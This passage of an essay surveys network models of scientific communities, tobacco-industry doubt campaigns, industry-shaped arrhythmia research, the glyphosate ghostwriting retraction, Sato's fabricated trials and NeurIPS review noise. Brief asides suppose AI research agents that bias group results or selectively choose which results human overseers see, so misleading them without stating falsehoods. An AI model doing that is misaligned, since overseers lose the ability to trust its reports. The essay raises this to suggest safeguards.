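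Limited communication also slows the spread of favourable results. If C and D had both obtained such results, full sharing would have persuaded all four researchers to use the new treatment immediately. In the line, A would still have preferred the old one.

### Speed, reliability and stubbornness

Zollman simulated this process 10,000 times for each network. In a cycle, each researcher communicates only with the two people on either side. In a complete network, everyone communicates with everyone else. A wheel is a cycle with one member connected to all the others. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by those in the wheel. Those in the complete network found it least often but were the fastest.

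He then tested every possible network of up to six people. Among common measures of network structure, the proportion of possible links present was the best predictor of success. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks would split into separate groups if any single link were removed. In densely connected groups, about four times as many researchers changed treatment after a disappointing round. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, such a group was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

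In his second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman used the ulcer story as his main example and asked whether stubbornness could replace limited communication. In this version the researchers are uncertain about both treatments. Each starts as if she had already seen α successes and β failures with a treatment, estimates its success rate as α ÷ (α + β), and adds real results to these counts. A researcher who starts with α = β = 2 and then sees 400 successes in 1,000 patients lowers her estimate from 50% to 40%. One who starts with α = β = 3,000 lowers it only to about 49%.

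When he drew the starting numbers from a narrow range (0 to 4), sparse networks were again more reliable. When he drew them from a very wide range (up to 7,000), the complete network was by far the most reliable. Stubborn researchers kept testing both treatments for a long time, and full communication eventually gave them enough evidence to agree. In sparse networks, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

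A community therefore needs transient diversity, meaning that its members should eventually agree, but not too soon. Zollman suggests that the bacterial idea might have survived if fewer people had read Palmer's paper, or if the idea's supporters had been harder to persuade. If both had been true, he thinks, doctors might still disagree about what causes ulcers.

### When sparse communication stops helping

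Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the 2007 simulations with a much wider range of settings. They found that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult, which in the model means few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the treatments. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage disappeared because misleading rounds, in which the better treatment cures fewer than half the patients, fell from about 25% of rounds at 51% to about 5% at 52.5%.

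Larger groups also gain little from communicating less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations, and the cycle found it in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. Few medical communities would wait about 100 times as long to avoid an error that occurs less than 1% of the time.

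Other models favour dense communication. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied researchers who sometimes try the option they think is worse. When the researchers do so often enough, complete networks outperform cycles. Holman and Bruner added biased members who try to sway the others, and the more connected communities again did better. But when Mason, Jones and Goldstone had volunteers search for high payoffs, the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches.

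Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding data from scientists. Some researchers can keep testing the less promising option, or the field can require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Both remedies let everyone use all the evidence. They might also suit AI research agents that read one another's results as soon as they appear. Communities needed transient diversity in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, while the benefit of sparse networks was less robust.

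The ulcer case is a poor illustration of Zollman's argument about communication. Radomski and colleagues conclude that Palmer's paper cannot have ended a research programme that was already largely inactive, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example. They also point out that when a flawed study circulates widely, more people have a chance to notice the flaw. Zollman's model leaves this out because its misleading results come only from bad luck, which testing more patients would correct, whereas staining more samples by Palmer's method would have repeated his mistake. In the model, any network also succeeds on easy problems, and the large difference in healing that Marshall found would have made ulcers one of them.

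Another part of the model does fit the ulcer case. Once everyone prefers the old option, nobody produces evidence about the new one, so a mistaken preference can last indefinitely. Doctors who treated acid learned a lot about it but almost nothing about antibiotics.

### Credit and the division of labour

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens proposed that ambition can keep researchers spread across rival approaches, even if nobody is stubborn or ignores evidence. As Zollman summarises their work, science rewards whoever succeeds first, so a researcher may gain more by joining a less popular approach, even one she thinks is probably wrong.

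Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two approaches, and everyone agrees that the first has an 80% chance of being correct and the second 20%. If the first approach is correct, *m* researchers working on it will make the discovery with probability *m* ÷ (*m* + 10), and the same formula applies to the second. Each person working on the successful approach is equally likely to be first and get all the credit.

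| How researchers choose | First approach | Second approach | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on the likelier approach | 100 | 0 | 73% |
| Everyone seeks the most credit | 86 | 14 | 83% |
| A planner maximises the chance of a discovery | 70 | 30 | 85% |

If everyone works on the first approach, each has about a 0.7% chance of winning the credit. The first person to switch to the second has a 1.8% chance. Researchers keep switching until the two chances are equal, which happens when 14 people work on the second approach. By each pursuing credit, they therefore come close to the best division of labour without anyone organising it.

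Zollman objects that the credit account requires scientists to work on theories they think are false. In his model, they always work on the theory they believe is best, and limited information keeps their choices diverse. The credit account also assumes that researchers know each approach's chance of success and that everyone recognises a success when it happens. Under these assumptions, a run of bad results cannot mislead the community, because nobody's beliefs change along the way.

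Credit also gives researchers too little reason to work on an idea that nearly everyone considers hopeless. In this example, nobody switches to the second approach unless its chance of being correct is above about 9%. Many doctors believed that bacteria could not survive in stomach acid, so they would probably have put the chance that bacteria caused ulcers well below 9%. Lykoudis worked on the bacterial explanation for two decades because he was convinced it was right, but nobody would give him the trial that could have convinced others.

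## Tobacco companies and manufactured doubt

American tobacco companies disputed the evidence against cigarettes even though their own research had already linked smoking to health risks. They wanted the question to stay open, and they kept the public in doubt after scientists had settled it. By contrast, the researchers in the earlier histories wanted the right answer, however weak their studies were, and the officials who refused Lykoudis his trial thought he was wrong.

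### What scientists learned, and when

In 1950 British and American teams published case-control studies of lung cancer, which compared the pasts of people who had the disease with those of similar people who didn't. In London hospitals, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found only 2 non-smokers among 649 men with lung cancer, but 27 among 649 other male patients. The odds of lung cancer were about 14 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham found a similar pattern in the United States.

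Sceptics objected that some hidden trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the tobacco industry, suggested a genetic one. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking does not cause cancer, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. In the earlier hormone example, a trait a little over twice as common among users was enough to create a false benefit. Observational studies can therefore settle a question without a randomised trial if the effect is large enough.

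The public and Congress took longer than the health authorities to accept the conclusion.

| Year | Scientists and health authorities | The American public and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Large case-control studies link smoking to lung cancer | |
| 1957–58 | Britain's Medical Research Council and the US Surgeon General accept that smoking is a cause | 44% tell Gallup that smoking causes cancer |
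| 1964 | The Surgeon General's committee confirms this for men after a full review | |
| 1966–68 | | Cigarette packets carry a mild warning, and 78% tell Gallup that smoking causes cancer |
| 1971 | | A ban on television and radio advertising takes effect |
| 2009 | | Congress gives the FDA power to regulate tobacco |

The 1964 committee was hard to dismiss as partisan, because the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, had let the industry object to any proposed member.

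### How the companies kept the question open

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) retells the tobacco industry's early campaign, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* told its huge readership that cigarettes caused cancer. In 1953, Wynder's group reported that cigarette tar caused tumours when painted on mice, and newspapers nationwide covered the story. That December, the heads of six tobacco companies, advised by the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, agreed to respond to the scientific findings with science of their own.

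In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were safe and promised to pay for research. The money went to a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee under the geneticist C. C. Little. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to the industry.

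Some of the research the tobacco industry supported was sound. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped the companies by giving them another cause to talk about.

An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, more than forty years after the 1964 report, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

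It is hard to tell how much of the delay the companies caused. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians, so public opinion and the law might have changed slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues built a model to see what such a campaign could do without those other influences.

### Misleading people with real results

They started from Zollman's network model, in which researchers compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. In the tobacco case, the better treatment stands for the truth the industry wants to hide. They added policymakers, who run no experiments, begin sceptical and hear from some of the scientists. They also added a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on to the policymakers only those in which the better treatment did badly. The propagandist does not fabricate results or influence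 the scientists.

Suppose 20 scientists each give ten patients per round the better treatment, which works 55% of the time. By chance, about 26% of their studies will be misleading, with more failures than successes. Each success multiplies a policymaker's odds that the treatment is better by 1.22, and each failure divides them by 1.22, so the combined effect depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. On average, a study has one more success than failure. Together, the misleading studies in each round have about 16 more failures than successes.

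A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists therefore gains about 10 points from them and loses about 16 through the propagandist. Her odds on the truth fall by more than two-thirds in a typical round. If she starts out 25% sure of the truth, she will be about 0.1% sure after five rounds. The scientists, who see one another's results without the propagandist's selection, become nearly certain of the truth in the same five rounds.

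She can protect herself by listening to more scientists, and she needs fewer of them when their studies are larger:

| Patients per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Scientists she must hear, out of 20, to move toward the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 1 |

The propagandist gets some of his power from repetition, because the policymaker hears some misleading studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If she counted each study once, hearing from 9 of the 20 scientists would be enough even with ten patients per study. When Weatherall and colleagues ran simulations without double counting, the propagandist was weaker, but the general pattern was the same.

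Adding scientists does not necessarily help. If the number of scientists doubles to 40 but the policymaker still hears from only ten, the propagandist has twice as many misleading studies to pass on. Slow agreement can also hurt. Although Zollman found that disagreement protects scientists from settling on a wrong answer, a long debate gives the propagandist more time and more material while he is winning.

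A company can also run its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. If it has enough money to treat 1,000 patients, its best strategy is to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment fails. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly give the correct result. Having more independent scientists does help against this strategy. Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is often more effective for the company, since it costs little and avoids the suspicion that company research attracts.

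Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used this rule to get its side on air. In the model, a "fair" journalist reports one study for each side in every round. With ten patients per study, such a pair provides on average about a quarter as much evidence for the truth as two random studies. The audience still tends toward the truth, but much more slowly.

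### How well the model fits smoking

In the model, propaganda fails when the effect is large. Smoking multiplies the odds of lung cancer many times over, so the companies should have had few misleading studies to share. But cancer takes decades to appear and most smokers never get it, so personal experience taught people little, and most people heard directly from few scientists or none. The companies also used methods the model leaves out, such as research on other causes of cancer.

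Weatherall and colleagues accept that their model cannot prove what caused the delay, but argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to blame the campaign. The model shows that such a campaign can work on difficult questions even if everyone reasons well and no one lies. The low-powered studies that filled psychology and depression genetics with false findings also produce misleading results for anyone who wants to use them.

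### Honest researchers and friendly methods

Selective sharing does not change the scientists' own beliefs, but a biased member of the research community can. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), Holman and Bruner model a member whose experiments favour the worse option and whose behaviour no evidence changes. They conclude that the honest researchers never converge on the truth while such a member remains. One remedy they explore is to let researchers choose whom to trust. Weatherall and colleagues note that researchers who can ignore results that seem too unlikely do better when studies are large, because a biased source is then easier to recognise.

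A community can also become biased even when every member is honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. Many cardiologists believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could sometimes make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out, while Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged them by whether the arrhythmias stopped, which took days or weeks.

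Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. They arranged a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and had Morganroth chair it. Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. Well-funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels, and by the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quick measure.

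In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. One estimate holds them responsible for tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Some of the industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial. They had held their views before they received the money, so Holman and Bruner argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone.

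Their model, also based on Zollman's, works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a success rate of 45% against 50%.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method of measuring success, so the drug looks better to some than to others.
3. Researchers occasionally leave. Each newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, and the more experiments a researcher runs, the more likely newcomers are to learn from that person.
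4. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is.

Suppose the researchers each run 75 experiments per round and four of them use methods the company likes. Without funding, those four train 20% of newcomers. If the company pays each of them for 100 more experiments, they train about 37%. As their students replace other researchers, the company has more people to fund.

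In the simulations, even small amounts of funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. The manipulation fails completely if all researchers measure success the same way, because the company then has no differences in method to select for. But relying on one method is risky, because the community would have no way to notice if it were wrong.

Independent funding can make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency supports anyone who runs at least 75 experiments, and researchers' own output is spread evenly between 50 and 100. Half of them would qualify without help. If the company pays for 20 extra experiments by each researcher it funds, 90% of those researchers will qualify, so the agency adds to the company's effect. In the simulations, the community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded work in choosing whom to support. Many of the real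 arrhythmia researchers with industry money also received grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

### The glyphosate review

Readers cannot allow for a company's influence if they don't know about it. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee proposed that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

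The review had 614 citations in Web of Science. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and Oreskes found that it was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. They write in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) that the vast majority of papers citing it don't mention its origins, and that public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to mention the ghostwriting, but others removed the notes, arguing that the journal had never retracted the paper.

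Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction in July 2025, and the journal retracted the review late that year. Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him and that the journal could have acted in 2017. His notice objected that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without acknowledgment, and that its conclusion on cancer relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed.

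Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call for the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 signatories argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to those studies reached the same conclusion. They also point out that Williams's medical college investigated in 2017 and found no evidence of ghostwriting. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgements made Monsanto's involvement clear.

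Ten of the signatories disclosed jobs, consulting or legal work that could give them an interest in glyphosate. Another, Helmut Greim, led one of the later reviews they cite as support. The publisher of that review is investigating it and one other over ghostwriting claims, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

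The retraction affects how much evidence readers think they have. They took the review for the judgement of three independent scientists, and each paper that cites it can make the same company studies look like additional support, which resembles the double counting in the tobacco model. The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes it as probably carcinogenic, while many regulators consider it safe when used as directed. The US Environmental Protection Agency has said that its new assessment will not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

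### A few biased members

A few biased researchers can do a lot of damage if they produce much of the evidence. Suppose ten researchers share all their results on a treatment that works 55% of the time. Nine are honest and treat ten patients each per round, so together they average nine more successes than failures. If the tenth is biased and also treats ten patients, he has to report almost total failure to offset their results. If he treats 100, he needs to report a success rate of only 45.5%, which looks ordinary to anyone who thinks the treatment may be slightly worse than the old one. An AI researcher instance that runs more experiments than the others in its group could have the same influence with an equally small bias.

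Industrial selection could also happen among AI researchers, even with no company involved and no dishonest agents. If an organisation keeps copying the agents that produce the most results, quick methods will spread, including ones that make a system look safer than it is.

The people overseeing these researchers, like the policymakers, would be able to read only a small part of the work. An AI system that chose which results they saw could mislead them without reporting anything false. They could guard against this by reading randomly chosen results, or a pooled total that counts every experiment once.

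Comparing members' records can expose a biased member if they all work on the same question. In the example with ten researchers, the gap between the biased member's success rate and everyone else's could easily be chance after one round. After ten rounds it would be about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But the comparison shows only that their results differ, and the majority may be wrong. Cardiologists knew they disagreed about how to measure the benefit of arrhythmia drugs, but they learned which measure was misleading only when a large trial counted deaths.

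## Fabricated bone trials and the slow spread of retractions

A research community that finds an error still has to stop relying on it. The ghostwritten glyphosate review stayed in the literature for eight years after Monsanto's emails became public. The fabricated trials of Yoshihiro Sato, a bone researcher at a hospital in southern Japan, show a similar delay in more detail. Critics had questioned his results in print by 2007. Journals retracted most of his trials between 2015 and 2019, but few of the medical reviews and guidelines that had used them changed.

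### How four researchers detected the fabrication

Sato published more than 200 papers, including 33 clinical trials with a reported total of 5,894 patients. According to Science (2018), Alison Avenell, a clinical nutritionist at the University of Aberdeen, became suspicious in 2006 while reviewing research on vitamin D and fractures. Two of Sato's trials, one in stroke patients and one in people with Parkinson's disease, reported the same average body mass index. She found other anomalies and left his work out of her review.

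Other readers had doubts too. Three Cambridge researchers marvelled in a letter to a journal that Sato had recruited 374 stroke patients in four months. In 2007 another letter questioned two trials with 780 patients between them. Sato claimed to have assessed them all every four weeks for 18 months, which would mean about 39 assessments every working day. He replied that other, unnamed hospitals had taken part, and the journal apparently accepted this. The letter writers had also found 11 other trials by Sato, nearly all with extremely large effects, but the editors wouldn't let them name the journals involved. Several early critics thought his odd results might reflect something particular to Japan.

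In 2012 Avenell took up the question again with Mark Bolland, Andrew Grey and Greg Gamble of the University of Auckland. Bolland looked at the tables that describe each group of patients before treatment. When patients are assigned to groups at random, the P values for differences in age, weight and other characteristics should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about a fifth should be above 0.8. In Sato's trials more than half were, which meant the groups were more alike than random assignment would normally make them.

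Bolland's test covered more than 500 variables. About 100 should have had P values above 0.8, but more than 250 did. Variables within a trial are related, which makes the result less striking, but the excess would still be about four standard deviations if each trial counted as only one observation. Any reader with the published papers could have done the same calculation years earlier.

### From detection to retraction

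In March 2013 the team submitted its analysis to *JAMA*, a leading medical journal that had published one of Sato's trials. Two years later the editors said that Sato's hospital had not responded, that they would publish an "expression of concern" about their own paper, and that the team should contact the other journals itself. *JAMA Internal Medicine* rejected the manuscript. Another journal promised to investigate Sato's papers but would not publish the analysis, and a third thought it inappropriate to get involved. *Neurology* finally published it in December 2016. By then journals had retracted 10 of the 33 trials, all but one in journals the team had contacted. By May 2019 the total had reached 27 (Avenell, Stewart and colleagues, 2019, *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*).

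Most trial retractions come sooner after publication. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,330 retracted randomised trials for the VITALITY project in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. Half of the retractions came within 21.3 months of publication, but a quarter took more than seven years. The true delays are longer, because these figures leave out bad trials that no journal has retracted yet. Xu and colleagues also cite an estimate that journals take a median of 22.1 months to publish a first correction after someone submits a concern.

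The papers that matter most may take the longest to retract, which gives any false results in them more time to spread into other people's work. According to *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews*, retracted papers cited in systematic reviews took an average of 7.0 years to be withdrawn, compared with 3.2 years for the others.

### One trial's path into a guideline

In 2005 Sato published a trial of 200 elderly women with Alzheimer's disease. He reported 15 hip fractures among the 100 untreated women and 2 among the 100 who took vitamin K with vitamin D and calcium. The next year Sarah Cockayne and colleagues included this trial and two others by Sato in a meta-analysis of vitamin K and fractures. The pooled odds ratio for hip fracture was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47), so vitamin K seemed to cut the odds by 77%.

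Cockayne's group also repeated the calculation without the three Sato trials, because they came from a single centre and their patients had an unusually high risk of fractures. This gave an odds ratio of 0.30, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.74. The estimate barely changed, but the remaining data were compatible with anything from a 95% reduction in the odds to a 74% increase. In a standard meta-analysis, the width of the interval reflects how much information the trials supply, and by that measure Sato's three trials had supplied about 85% of the total.

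Anyone who read the 2006 paper closely could therefore have seen that its main conclusion depended on one researcher. The published version of Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guidelines cited the paper as the only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and did not mention the second calculation. Cockayne's group corrected the paper in 2018. *Does vitamin K affect BMD and fracture risk?* (Kronemyer, 2019) reports that the updated review covered 36 trials and found no evidence that vitamin K improves bone density or prevents vertebral fractures in postmenopausal women or people with osteoporosis. Vitamin K may reduce other fractures, but the evidence is insufficient.

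Avenell and colleagues traced 12 of Sato's trials into 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials, and by late 2018 the vitamin K review was the only one they could find that had been reassessed. They judged that 13 of the 32 reviews and guidelines would probably reach different findings without Sato's data, and they were unsure about another eight.

Eight trials in real patients also cited Sato's fabricated results as part of their rationale, according to Science. One was a Dutch study that gave B vitamins or a placebo to 2,919 elderly people for two years, partly because he had reported a large benefit. The vitamins had no effect on fractures.

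### How much retracted trials change

The VITALITY project measured this kind of dependence across medicine. Xu and colleagues found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from retracted trials. They recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted data. In 8.4% the effect changed direction, and in 16.0% it gained or lost statistical significance. These are three of the changes:

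| Meta-analysis | Retracted trials | Result with them | Result without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K and hip fracture (odds ratio), from Avenell and colleagues | 3 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.30 (0.05 to 1.74) |
| Letrozole against clomiphene, number of dominant follicles in fertility treatment (difference), from Xu and colleagues | 1 of 4 | −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89) | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) |
| Droperidol against granisetron, nausea (risk ratio), from Xu and colleagues | 16 of 19 | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33) |

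In the fertility example, removing one trial reversed the direction of the result and made it statistically significant. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most fragile.

The VITALITY figures measure how much conclusions depended on the retracted trials, not how much fraud had distorted them. Removing trials that journals had retracted for reasons unrelated to data changed statistical significance in 16.0% of cases, about as often as removing trials with data problems (15.7%). Dropping any trial from a small meta-analysis can change its significance. Earlier studies disagree about the effect of removing retracted data. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one sample of 229 meta-analyses in which it made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it altered more than half.

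Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that cited reviews whose results had changed substantially. Some did not use the affected result, so fewer than 157 gave advice that depended on it. More than a third of the 847 reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Checking for retractions before publication could have prevented the problem in those reviews.

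### Why corrections stop partway

Retraction does reduce a paper's influence. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes a study of 250 retracted articles in which citations fell after retraction for 96% of them. But researchers who still cite retracted papers rarely seem to know about the retraction. More than 94% of later citations in biomedicine don't mention it, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*. Avenell and colleagues checked 40 publications that cited Sato's trials after their retraction, and 34 expressed no concern. The databases were partly at fault. In July 2019, only 7 of the 12 trials were labeled as retracted in both of the medical databases they checked.

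In 2020, Avenell's group emailed those responsible for 86 reviews and guidelines that had used Sato's retracted trials, sending up to three monthly messages. A year later, only nine of the 86 had a published notice of any kind. Some authors replied that their paper was too old to revisit, that the retraction had come after publication, or that they lacked the resources for a new analysis. The contact for one guideline with more than 1,500 citations asked to be taken off the mailing list.

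Nine out of 86 is about 10%. If guideline writers responded to corrected reviews at the same rate, a correction would reach only about 1% of the guidelines that are two steps away from a retracted trial. Real rates will vary, but fewer corrections get through at each extra step. The false result spread easily because each author who cited it gained something, such as a stronger argument or a reason for a new trial, while an author who corrects an old review gains almost nothing. Avenell and her colleagues spent thousands of hours on Sato's papers, and she told Science that "no one ever thanks you for it". The team has proposed a levy on journals to fund an independent body to investigate such cases.

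Reference managers such as Zotero can now warn authors when a paper in their library has been retracted, which should keep some retracted work out of new papers. The warnings don't correct older papers that already used it.

### The Lesné paper

An error is harder to trace when it influences what people choose to study. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Aβ*56, a cluster of amyloid-beta, impaired memory in rats. Other researchers cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In 2022 the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag publicly questioned its images, and *Nature* retracted it in June 2024. The senior author, Karen Ashe, accepted that several figures had been manipulated but maintained that the conclusions were sound.

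The retraction removed evidence for one claim about one form of the protein, and the wider amyloid hypothesis did not depend on that claim. But nobody can work out where the field would be without the paper, whereas Cockayne's group could recalculate the vitamin K result without the fabricated trials. Some laboratories may have chosen projects or passed over alternatives because of the paper, and few of those decisions left a record.

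An organisation that ran AI researchers could handle cases like vitamin K much better than medicine does. If every agent recorded which results its conclusions relied on, the system could rerun the dependent analyses whenever someone withdrew a result. Xu and colleagues needed 60 trained student volunteers just to extract the data for their recalculations. These records would help less with the kind of influence the Lesné paper had, because an agent might drop a line of research after reading a false result without citing it.

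### Organised fraud and the rising number of retractions

Sato seems to have worked largely alone. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations that produce fraud in bulk. Paper mills sell fabricated or very poor articles to researchers who need publications, and brokers arrange for journals to accept them. One business guaranteed publication in journals listed on its website. When a major database stopped indexing some of these journals, the business replaced them with others.

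Some editors appear to have helped unreliable papers get published. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, 45 people, about 0.25% of the editors, handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of those that the journal later retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that the journal retracted. Peer review depends on the people who check a paper being independent of its authors, and in such a group they are not.

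Journals retracted roughly one paper in 100,000 around the year 2000 and about one in 10,000 in the following decade, according to *Propagation of errors in citation networks*. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of retracted articles doubles every 3.3 years, while the total number of articles doubles every 15. The share of papers retracted therefore doubles about every four years.

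This could be good news. More readers now look for errors, and journals act on more of what they find. The number of articles with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers and mostly report problems, doubles every 3.6 years, nearly as fast as retractions. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud may always have been common and may only now be getting detected. If so, retraction rates were low in the 1990s because few people checked.

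There is some evidence that the amount of fraud really does differ between fields. In six areas of RNA biology, journals published minor corrections at similar rates, between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, which suggests that researchers in each area checked the literature about equally. But the retraction rate ranged from about 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% for some research on RNA and cancer. It is harder to tell whether fraud is also growing over time. The number of suspected paper mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, but that count depends on screening methods, which have improved.

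Even if better detection explains all of the growth, journals have still not retracted most of the articles suspected of coming from paper mills. Richardson and colleagues collected 29,956 articles that specialists suspected and that could be matched to a publication database, and found that journals had retracted 28.7% of them. Because new suspect articles appear faster than journals retract old ones, the researchers expect that only about a quarter will ever be retracted.

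## Peer review and reproducibility in machine learning

Journals were able to retract Sato's trials, though it took them years. Machine learning researchers publish most of their work at annual conferences, which rarely correct or retract papers afterwards. Machine learning is also the human field most similar to that of AI alignment researchers, who train and test the same kinds of models and submit papers to the same conferences.

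Machine learning should correct itself more easily than medicine in one respect, because most of its experiments are programs. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can repeat one without recruiting patients or waiting to see whether they fall ill.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how consistent its own decisions are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back at that experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated it when the conference was more than five times as large. The reviewers in 2021 did not know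 that a second committee had the same paper.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. The review process had not become noisier as the conference grew.

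Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the 2021 chairs asked committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. The disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions that the committees had marked as borderline are counted as agreement. In other cases one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The committees also disagreed about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 of the 882 for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

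Cortes and Lawrence used a simple model to work out where the 2014 disagreement came from. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 from reviewers' shared view of a paper, 0.24 from differences in leniency, and 1.27 from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Once the chairs had corrected for leniency, these unshared opinions made up about half of the remaining variance. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and this much subjectivity, a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first one accepted. The real figure in 2014 was about 50%, and with such a small sample the gap could have been chance. But the figure was also about 50% in the 2021 experiment, which had more than four times as many acceptances,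 so the model probably leaves out some of the noise.

Among 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores also had no significant correlation with citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that the chairs could trace, higher scores did go with more citations. The chairs concluded that their process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a weak measure of quality, though, since some highly cited findings in psychology have failed to replicate.

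They also warned against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If mistakes are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, because a good paper that one committee rejects can then succeed with another. Reviewers that were all instances of one AI model might agree closely in an experiment like this one simply because they shared opinions.

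### What reviewers miss

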